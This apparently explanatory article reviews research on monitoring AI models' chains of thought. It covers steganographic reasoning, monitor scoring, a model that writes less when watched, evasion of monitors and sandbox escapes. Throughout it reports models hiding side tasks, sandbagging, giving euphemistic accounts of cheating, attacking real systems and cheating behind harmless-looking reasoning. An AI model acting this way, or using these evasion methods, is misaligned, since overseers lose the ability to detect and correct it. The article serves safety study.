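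Success at avoiding a word is weak evidence that a model can conceal a plan. One of Nishimura-Gasparian's tasks was a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that told the model not to use the word "uncertainty". GPT-OSS-20B solved it and simply didn't name the principle. But a low score doesn't guarantee that a model can't disguise its reasoning, because it might have its own reasons to shape its text and do it better then than when a user asks. OpenAI accepts that obeying instructions is only a proxy for what it would like to test, which is whether a model with bad goals can control its chain of thought to escape notice.

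### The search for hidden reasoning

According to *How dangerous is encoded reasoning*, only a few papers had tried to get models to disguise their reasoning, and in all of them the disguise was rudimentary or hid only a single bit, which is one yes-or-no fact. Hiding the baker's 48 alone would take about six bits, and a long proof would require hiding many such results in a row.

*Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* reports that models can learn to hide content in their reasoning text when training scores that text. This doesn't show that models also learn to do so under outcome-based reinforcement learning. The rewording test was reassuring on that point because it found no sign of hidden content in a chat model in 2023, but it predates reasoning models.

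OpenAI's test of Astra is the most relevant evidence about a current leading model. Astra had to work on a programming task while secretly solving an unrelated maths problem. OpenAI chose maths problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so a correct answer with no sign of the maths in its chain of thought would have been a strong sign of steganographic reasoning. With an easier problem, the same result could have meant that Astra had done the maths in a forward pass.

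GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some of the maths problems, although it could usually solve them when they were its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions caught it every time. The stronger model was therefore better at doing two tasks at once, but no better at hiding the second. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra.

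The monitor had an advantage because OpenAI had told it to look for irrelevant maths. A monitor without that instruction might miss more. The test also covers only one kind of secret task, and a model that fails to hide its reasoning when asked could still learn to hide it in later training. But the test gave Astra a good opportunity to show whether it could do long calculations behind innocent text.

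AISI noticed that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. This isn't evidence of disguise, because steganographic text has to appear to have an ordinary meaning, and these phrases look odd. AISI also expects some of them would make sense to a reader with the right context.

### Readable notes with a hidden purpose

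A model can mislead a reader without using a code. It can write down every step of its work in plain English but describe the work as something harmless. The model can still use these notes as working memory.

Astra's reasoning already has some of this character. In an OpenAI test with coding tasks that models could complete only by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to state that its workaround bypassed a constraint, while Astra often described the workaround as a normal way to divide code into modules. OpenAI calls this wording "mildly euphemistic" and says that it isn't necessarily deliberate. In another test, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Planted hints had much the same effect in older studies, so this ability isn't new, and a model could do it without intending to mislead.

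OpenAI replies that Astra doesn't seem able to hide its reasoning when a task requires writing it out, so the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that a model can work out without writing. This follows from the argument from necessity, since a model without a code must write any steps it can't do in its head in a form that people can read.

The reply holds for the steps themselves, but it offers less protection against a misleading account of their purpose. A model needs very little thought to decide to describe a workaround as tidy engineering, and can probably do so in a single pass. Models are also getting better at working without text, so the limit is moving. The secret maths was easy to spot partly because it was unrelated to the programming task. If harmful steps also looked like a normal part of the job, a reader could see them but would have to work out what they were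 for.

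## Have newer models become harder to monitor?

Newer models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning text. OpenAI and Google both report this about their latest models, less than a year after OpenAI had found little reason to worry. At OpenAI, most of the decline comes from GPT-6 Astra writing less than the model before it. When Astra does write at length, a monitor can usually judge it almost as well as it could judge the earlier model. AISI has also found that when monitors see only a model's actions, recent models get past them more often than older models did.

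Direct tests of monitorability measure whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can correctly identify what the tested model did, rather than how readable the text is.

### How to score a monitor

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the truth about each run, which they often can't observe. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the study behind OpenAI's December 2025 findings, gets around this with three kinds of test. The team built 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total.

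- **Intervention:** The researchers change one thing in the prompt and compare many runs with and without the change. In one test, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If it then gets more questions wrong, the warning is the cause, and the monitor should find signs of that. One chain of thought contained the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
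- **Process:** The problem has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. If the model gets it right, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find which.
- **Outcome property:** The result itself proves what happened. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

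Interventions are the hardest to score, because a wrong answer in a single run could be an ordinary mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore compare rates over many runs. They also tell the monitor in every run that the model received the warning, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to rely on what the model wrote or did.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears:

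score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model copies from an answer file in 100 runs and works the problem out in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the copied runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of each kind of run scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98.

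This score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, which makes it fairer for comparing models than more common measures such as F1. F1 averages the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. The monitor that is right 99% of the time gets an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating, but only about 0.17 if one run in a thousand does. However, a high score can hide a large share of false alarms. In the one-in-a-thousand case, the score would still be 0.98, even though about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

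### What OpenAI found in 2025

Guan and colleagues found that scores generally rose as chains of thought got longer. Scores were generally low when the monitor had only short chains of thought or only the model's actions. OpenAI's conclusion that most leading models were fairly easy to check therefore applies best to models that think for a medium or long time. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions, and monitors given everything did best.

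Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability scores rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs are a small sample and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

To study the effect of pretraining, OpenAI pretrained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much compute as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and programming tasks, and ran each one at several levels of thinking effort. Smaller models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor than equally capable larger ones, probably because a larger network does more computation per token and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

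A developer could therefore make its system easier to monitor by deploying the smaller model. The system would need more computing power to run and would perform slightly worse, a tradeoff that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Monitors also generally did better when they were larger or thought for longer, and extra thinking helped more when they could read the chain of thought. OpenAI found that questioning the model afterwards helped too, for example by asking whether it had used a hint or had done "something sketchy". The new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply, which suggests that models were less open with the user than in their reasoning. Monitors did very badly on one set of tests, which checks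 whether they can spot reasoning about how to please the user.

Guan and colleagues wrote that the trends so far gave no particular reason for worry. By November 2026, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they became more intelligent. It based this on two proxies, models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and their control over the reasoning text they do write, and called both imperfect. More direct evidence had come in September with Astra.

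### Astra writes less

OpenAI ran a slightly extended version of the 2025 tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main results, nobody told the models to hide anything. Sol monitored both models, which may have slightly favoured Sol if models are better at reading text in their own style. The results depended on what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
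|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains of thought |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher throughout |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths, including the very longest outputs |

At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every task when the monitor saw only the reasoning. Astra writes much less than Sol at this setting, and its chains of thought are more often empty or nearly empty, which leaves the monitor with little or nothing to read.

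When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but it generally had to run Astra at a higher effort setting than Sol to match the lengths. The comparison shows that Astra's text is about as informative as Sol's at the same length. This doesn't help a supervisor monitoring Astra at the setting people actually use, unless the developer is willing to pay for longer thinking.

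The results also varied by task.

| Task | Monitor sees only the reasoning | Monitor sees only actions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions with a patient's opinion added | Astra lower, even in long chains | Astra higher |
| Health questions with missing evidence | Gap mostly closes in long chains | – |
| Destructive actions | Astra lower, even in long chains | – |
| Secret side tasks | Gap mostly closes in long chains | Astra higher at high effort |
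| Impossible coding tasks | Astra lower in short chains, slightly higher in long ones | Astra higher |
| Getting the user's consent before acting | Astra slightly higher in long chains, but with few cases | Astra higher at medium effort |

The patient's opinion is the clearest case where length isn't the problem, because it shifted Astra's answers without appearing in Astra's reasoning. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found the reverse pattern in open models, which often acknowledged a hint only in their chains of thought.

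The higher scores for actions are less encouraging than they look. OpenAI names five tasks where the improvement was especially large, but Astra was more open about what had influenced it in only two of them, the patient-opinion questions and a set of science questions. In two others, the monitor had made mistakes about Sol. The fifth involved secret side tasks, in which both models leaked the same confidential figures while writing a recap of a conference. Sol hid the figures in acrostics, captions and image data. Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding them, usually putting them in encoded comments in the page's HTML, which were easy to spot.

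*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways that monitoring can fail: the text lacks the information, the text contains it in a form that nobody can follow, or the monitor misjudges clear text. Astra's losses are mostly of the first kind, which the paper treats as the most serious because a better reader can't recover something the model never wrote.

### When Astra tries to evade the monitor

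OpenAI also tested what happens when it tells a model to avoid detection. It built isolated copies of parts of its systems and gave the model unfinished coding tasks from employees' conversations, along with a second task to do in secret, such as disabling a monitor or transferring the parameters of a protected model. OpenAI did not show the monitors the second instruction.

Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning, especially at low effort and when OpenAI gave it step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Monitors that could see its actions did considerably better. A monitor that saw everything and was set to be very sensitive missed almost nothing.

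Such a sensitive monitor can raise many false alarms, which is a problem in daily use. OpenAI's working system pages the security team only for the most urgent cases, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering a page. In one run, it sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing genuine work on a benchmark, and described the change as a narrow, permitted test. The monitor received both the action and the description but didn't rate them suspicious enough to flag. More text wouldn't have helped much, because the monitor accepted Astra's account.

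Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. Sabotage usually leaves some trace in a system, but a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake, so the monitor depends heavily on the model's reasoning.

These results show what Astra can do when asked, but not that it would do the same unprompted. One evaluation comes closer to showing that. OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its chain of thought, and Astra sometimes responded by writing much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. Sol didn't react this way.

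### Getting out of the sandbox

AISI, which tests models from several developers before their release, described in May 2026 how oversight of AI systems might erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties AISI had been tracking were weakening, some faster than it had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for individual models.

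Two of the trends concern the written reasoning. Models can do more without it, and they have more control over what they write. On competition maths without written working, AISI now puts Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at 6 minutes at most. But recent models still struggle to leave specified content out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words.

In the most direct test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access and do. The monitor was shown only the models' actions. The table gives results for the weakest sandbox and counts only the runs in which the model tried to escape.

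| Model | Attempts that escaped without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | Under 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |
| DERWENT, a code name for the newest model tested | 32% |

AISI hasn't disclosed who makes DERWENT, the newest model. DERWENT wasn't the best at escaping, but it still escaped at more than twice the rate of the earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. An attempt counts as a success only if the model both gets out and avoids the alarm, so an older model might fail because it can't find a way out rather than because the monitor catches it. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better hacking rather than actions that are harder to judge.

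Either way, more escapes go unnoticed by the monitor, but the distinction affects how far the trend might go. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated series of actions. A better sandbox would help if stronger models mainly find simpler ways out, but it would help less if they also learn to make long attacks look like ordinary work.

AISI sees no sign that the overall trend will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents discussed this openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to tamper with the reasoning itself.

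### Gemini and Claude

Google's assessment of its latest model is similar to OpenAI's but milder. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", while its chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". These statements are compatible because, as with Astra, text can stay readable while giving a monitor less information.

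For Claude models, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's text was harder to read than its predecessors' but not more misleading overall. However, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that the attack would harm real people.

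A monitor could read every word of such reasoning and still be misled, because the text contains a harmless explanation and the monitor would have to notice that it doesn't hold up. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other developers' models, so the problem isn't limited to Claude.

Models' awareness of being tested makes all these measurements harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of its runs on one of AISI's pre-release tests, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Anthropic used tools that read the network's internal activity to look for effects on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36%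 for three earlier Claude models.

cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, it isn't clear how to adjust the other results. A model that thinks it is being watched might write less, as Astra sometimes did, which would make it look harder to monitor than it is in ordinary use. It might also behave better than usual, so that the evaluation misses the misbehaviour that a monitor would most need to catch.

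### Less to reveal, or less revealed?

Astra seems to misbehave less than Sol. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' work, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Perhaps Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating material because Astra has fewer bad plans to write down.

The true positive rate covers only runs where the behaviour happened, so a model can't lower its score just by misbehaving less often. This rules out the simplest version of the argument. But rarer misbehaviour makes the score less certain. For some tests, OpenAI reports a result if there are at least three cases of the behaviour. With three cases, one more miss lowers the true positive rate by about 33 percentage points.

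A newer model can look harder to monitor just because training has removed its most obvious cheating. Suppose an older model cheats in 100 runs. In 90 of them the cheating is blatant, and the monitor catches all of it. In the other 10 it is subtle, and the monitor catches 5, so the true positive rate is 95%. Better training then removes the blatant cheating and leaves the subtle kind as it was. The new model cheats in 10 runs and the monitor catches 5. The true positive rate falls to 50%, although the monitor is as good as before and still misses 5 runs.

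This may explain part of Astra's decline on tasks that involve misbehaviour. It can't explain the results on the patient-opinion questions, where the added opinion did shift Astra's answers but the reasoning didn't show it. It also doesn't explain why much of the gap closes when Astra writes more, since the shorter reasoning left out relevant information that the longer reasoning included.

Conversely, Astra might appear to behave better partly because it is harder to monitor, since a monitor counted the 34 and the 73. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch Astra's misbehaviour at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI finds that many kinds of severe misbehaviour are visible from actions alone, and Astra's actions were no harder to judge than Sol's.

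Apollo Research found a much larger difference by counting false data labels. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had little time for testing and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. At one high effort setting, Astra wrote this in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI left out the coding simulation runs where either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check covers only suspicions that the models wrote down.

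A supervisor mainly needs to know how much misbehaviour gets past the monitor, which is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor misses. If a new model misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses twice as large a share, the same amount gets through. For everyday overreach, such as deleting data without permission, less may well get through with Astra than with Sol, although the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. For deliberate, planned misbehaviour, neither the rate nor the share missed is known. OpenAI's simulation has a separate severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor didn't assign it to any run of either model.

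## Is capability itself the cause, or the way models are trained?

Both capability and training methods make reasoning less legible. Better pretraining makes a model more capable and also lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, so part of the loss comes with capability itself. Developers also make reasoning text less informative when they score it or reward a model for keeping it short, though researchers have partly reversed this effect with further training. For GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the decline came from each cause.

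A new model usually has a better pretrained network, more reinforcement learning and newer data than its predecessor, and sometimes a new architecture. Comparing the two models can't show which of these changes made the new one harder to monitor.

### Four parts of development

In a November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI separately examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data affect two abilities that could weaken monitoring: reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling the chain of thought. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over the chain of thought.

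A model that reasons well without writing can leave a monitor with nothing to read, and a model with good control over what it writes could write plenty but omit what the monitor needs. Reasoning without writing is closely tied to capability, since developers want pretraining to lower perplexity, while control over written reasoning depends more on what they choose to train the model on.

OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect proxies. The study therefore gives reasons to expect monitoring to get harder, but it doesn't measure how many cases of misbehaviour a monitor would miss.

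OpenAI's result for model-written data may help explain why Claude models reason in fairly plain English, if newer models learned from the text of older ones whose reasoning Anthropic had put under training pressure. If so, the effects of that pressure could persist through later generations of models after a developer removes it, and plain reasoning would be weaker evidence that a model is writing down whatever helps it most. This explanation is a conjecture about Claude, but the result makes it more plausible that a model can pick up habits of reasoning from another model's text.

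### Why better prediction means less writing

There is reason to expect perplexity and unwritten reasoning to improve together, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting each token in one forward pass, and people often leave out their working. A textbook might state the baker's problem and print only "6" at the back. A network that can do the sum internally will give that 6 a higher probability than one that can't, so its perplexity will be lower.

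draganover's compilation from December 2026 supports this. The perplexity of a pretrained network correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. draganover argues that changes of architecture can add to the effect, and that every leading lab should publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

The correlation alone can't show that pretraining is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a family of models is better evidence, because the larger models were generally harder to monitor even though all of them were trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Later training therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

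Improvement in unwritten reasoning is the hardest cause to remove, because a developer would have to give up better pretraining to prevent it. By contrast, a developer could stop scoring reasoning text tomorrow and lose little.

### Reinforcement learning can go either way

Reinforcement learning doesn't have one consistent effect on how well people can monitor a model. A small OLMo-3 model lost nearly all its control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, while Astra's control grew. In March 2026, OpenAI cautioned that it didn't understand why leading models still had little control, or know whether this would last as models improved.

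The tasks used in training may explain some of the difference. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* studies the early stages of reinforcement learning across several model families and kinds of training data. Monitorability often improved even though nobody was training for it, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the data. Varied data and instruction-following data were especially important. Excessively hard tasks brought almost no gain compared with tasks of medium difficulty, and a longer context during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

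That last result shows how a training setting can make the more capable of two models the less monitorable one. It also complicates the finding that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. Giving a model room to write more during training need not have the same effect as having it write more afterwards.

The same paper looks at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In more monitorable models, the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the reasoning. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but this result is a reason to doubt that a higher monitorability score always means a model relies more on its written reasoning. A model might score well because its reasoning and answer both follow the prompt closely.

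### Did Astra fall further than capability predicts?

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they score and text they leave alone.
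- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Better pretraining is part of rising capability, but the supervised messages come from how companies use their models. Control over reasoning might come from either. Pachocki doesn't say how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline. OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and denies that architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought caused it.

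Some observers doubt that capability alone explains how well Astra reasons without a written chain of thought (CoT). One rough extrapolation from its general ability gives a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on competition maths, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. OpenAI also changed its account of reinforcement learning, saying in March that it reduced control and by November that it increased control. Astra reportedly uses some recurrent depth, which would help it reason without writing.

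The argument from the horizon is the best of these, but it has two weaknesses. The test problems may have been in Astra's training data. The extrapolation is also based on general ability, which reflects pretraining along with everything else. If Astra's pretraining improved more than its overall ability did, we would expect an unusually large gain in unwritten reasoning even without a hidden cause. OpenAI could test this by checking whether Astra's horizon fits the relationship between perplexity and horizon in its earlier models.

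Another argument is that Astra's reasoning became less informative mainly where an honest account might count against it, such as on destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. Astra may have learned to leave such details out of its written reasoning. But the same pattern could appear because a model needs little written reasoning to delete a file or defer to a patient.

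Pretraining data may also be a cause. The web now contains a lot of discussion of how labs monitor chains of thought, and a model trained on it may learn what monitors look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* provides some experimental support for the general idea. It reports three ways of making a model's reasoning less monitorable, one of which is training on invented documents. It is unknown whether ordinary web text has had this effect on Astra.

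### What happens when developers score the text

Researchers understand direct pressure on reasoning text better than any other cause, because they can apply it deliberately while keeping the rest of the training the same. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed how useful the text can be for monitoring and how scoring it can make it less useful.

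Their first experiment took place while OpenAI was training a leading model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to cheat that spread to nearly every training task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip tests. The researchers could find both cheats afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew how many instances a monitor should have caught.

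| What GPT-4o saw as the monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

GPT-4o was much weaker than the model it was monitoring. It did well because the model often stated its plan outright, and in one case wrote that it could "fudge" the result.

Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model for such plans, in tasks where it could edit the tests. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they restored the originals. Without any penalty on its chain of thought, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and GPT-4o could detect nearly all of the cheating from the chain of thought alone.

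With the monitor's verdict added to the reward, the model at first became more capable and cheated no more than before. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. A model can avoid a penalty on stated plans either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and this model ended up doing the latter. The comparison run used the same kind of model on the same tasks, so the difference came from the scoring and not from greater capability.

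Developers have also scored reasoning text by accident, and this doesn't always do visible damage. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a case at OpenAI in which AI graders could see some recent models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found little sign that this harmed monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. The review notes that Anthropic has accidentally scored reasoning too.

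The difference from Baker and colleagues' experiment may come from what the scoring rewards. If a grader can see the reasoning but mostly judges the answer, the text barely affects the reward. Penalizing stated plans to cheat is more dangerous when cheating still earns rewards, because the penalty then conflicts with the rest of the training. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1 in one language creates much less conflict, since the model can express the same plan in any language.

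### Pressure that reaches the text indirectly

Some developers therefore try to score only what comes after the reasoning. OpenAI has tried to do this since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from training pressure in the long run. If users could read it, it would have to meet the same standards as an answer, and OpenAI would have a reason to train it. A secondary reason was to prevent other companies from copying the model.

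But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that scoring only outputs can still lead a model to produce reasoning that hides its bad behaviour. This can happen in two ways. A model trained to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because each token depends on the ones before it, a safe-looking chain of thought can make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

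Suppose a coding model must summarise its changes, and a grader marks down summaries that mention disabled tests. Attempts in which the model's reasoning never mentions the disabled tests will more often end in a summary that doesn't mention them either, so training will favour those attempts even though the grader never sees the reasoning. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each route.

This makes Pachocki's point about supervised messages more serious. An agent that reports to users, instructs other agents and calls tools produces a lot of text that developers have good reasons to score, and its private reasoning appears right beside that text.

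Even careful use of a monitor may apply some pressure. If developers repair only the training tasks where a monitor has detected cheating, the remaining cheats are the ones it can't detect, and training may reinforce those. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect but considered it possible.

### Paying a model to be brief

Every token adds expense and delay, so developers often reward a model for reaching the right answer with fewer of them. Without directly rewarding concealment, this length penalty discourages steps that aren't needed for the answer but that a monitor may need. For example, "the user's hint says D, so I'll go with that" is useful to a supervisor but doesn't raise the model's score.

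To measure the damage, the team behind *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty. An AI judge graded the model's coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, in the way Emmons and colleagues had, and the researchers combined the two grades:

monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

A trace that scores 0 on either grade therefore scores 0 overall. Average scores fell modestly, and they fell further as training went on. On graduate science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. It fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad set of exam questions.

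A small loss on this scale may still matter if the missing sentence is the one a monitor needs. NeuronFeed, an AI news site, describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different target lengths. The models with shortened reasoning mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, but the hints swayed their answers almost as much as before.

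Length penalties also make it harder to tell why a new model's chain of thought is short. Astra writes much less than Sol at the same setting. This might be because it needs fewer written steps, because training rewarded brevity, or both. The text would look much the same in each case, but a developer could relax a length penalty far more easily than undo better pretraining.

### Rewarding text that is informative

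If training can make reasoning less informative, it should also be able to make it more informative. The simplest approach is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges its behaviour correctly, but earlier attempts brought limited and inconsistent gains. This approach also requires researchers to know in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* takes a different approach, which rewards text for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The quantity is conditional mutual information. With *X* as the prompt, *Z* as the chain of thought, *O* as the output and *H* as uncertainty, it is

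*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

In words, it is how much less uncertain a reader of the prompt becomes about the output after also reading the chain of thought. To estimate it, the researchers have the model attempt the same prompt *n* times. For each attempt, with chain of thought *zᵢ* and output *oᵢ*, the reward is

*rᵢ* = (1 / length of *oᵢ*) × log [ *p*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) / average*ₖ* *p*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) ]

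The fraction divides the probability of the output after its own chain of thought by that output's average probability across all *n* chains of thought.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task and cheats in one. For simplicity, assume it can write only one cheating program and one honest one, and ignore the division by length. If the model announces its plan each time, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.9 after the text from its own attempt and 0.1 after the text from each of the other three. The average is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If the model instead writes something bland like "I'll implement the function now" every time, the cheating program has a probability of 0.3 after all four texts, and the reward is log(0.3 / 0.3) = 0, although the model cheats just as often.

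The model could also earn the high reward by using a coded phrase. If it wrote "good morning" before every cheating program and never otherwise, the text would predict the output perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had already shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may be unable to extract the information in the text.

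To discourage codes, the later method limits how far the model's outputs after any given chain of thought can differ from the original model's. The original model wouldn't usually cheat after writing "good morning", so the limit discourages using that phrase as a code for cheating. It doesn't restrict which chains of thought the model writes. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so training concentrates on the rest.

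### How much comes back

The researchers tried this on three models with damaged reasoning. The first was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 training steps with a length penalty. The table shows the results under the looser of two limits on how far the outputs could change.

| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad exam questions | 42.4% | 82.2% |
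| Competition maths | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The science result is the most impressive, because the model regained over half of what it had lost while giving up only a fifth of the savings from compression. On competition maths, it gave up 27.5% of the savings to regain 23.6% of the loss, and undoing part of the compression might have worked about as well. The additional training used science questions, so the method seems to work best on questions similar to the training data.

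The second model was harder to repair. The researchers had trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Its programs often failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for writing more, its chains of thought were almost the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating, so longer text explains little of the gain.

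Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the honest programs, and far fewer programs were correct. The limit therefore reduced detection somewhat but made the monitor much more usable. With the limit, the monitor caught only 37.4% of the remaining cheating, while Baker and colleagues caught 95% in a model whose text nobody had scored. This kind of damage appears much easier to avoid than to repair.

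*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that the method also improved the third model, which had become less monitorable after training on invented documents. The method helped models whose reasoning was undamaged too. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses on three benchmarks, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer.

A model can improve its score by revealing a plan it used to hide or by switching to a different plan that it will describe. The objective rewards both equally. A supervisor might be happy with either, but if a model drops only the cheats that are easy to explain, the hidden ones will remain.

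It isn't clear how much this approach could offset the effects of better pretraining. If a model can answer a question without written reasoning, the right answer is about equally likely after any chain of thought, so the reward is close to zero whatever the text contains. More detailed outputs, such as programs and explanations, provide a stronger training signal. The tests show that some training damage is reversible, but they used deliberately damaged models much weaker than Astra, so they don't show that OpenAI could restore Astra's reasoning to Sol's level.

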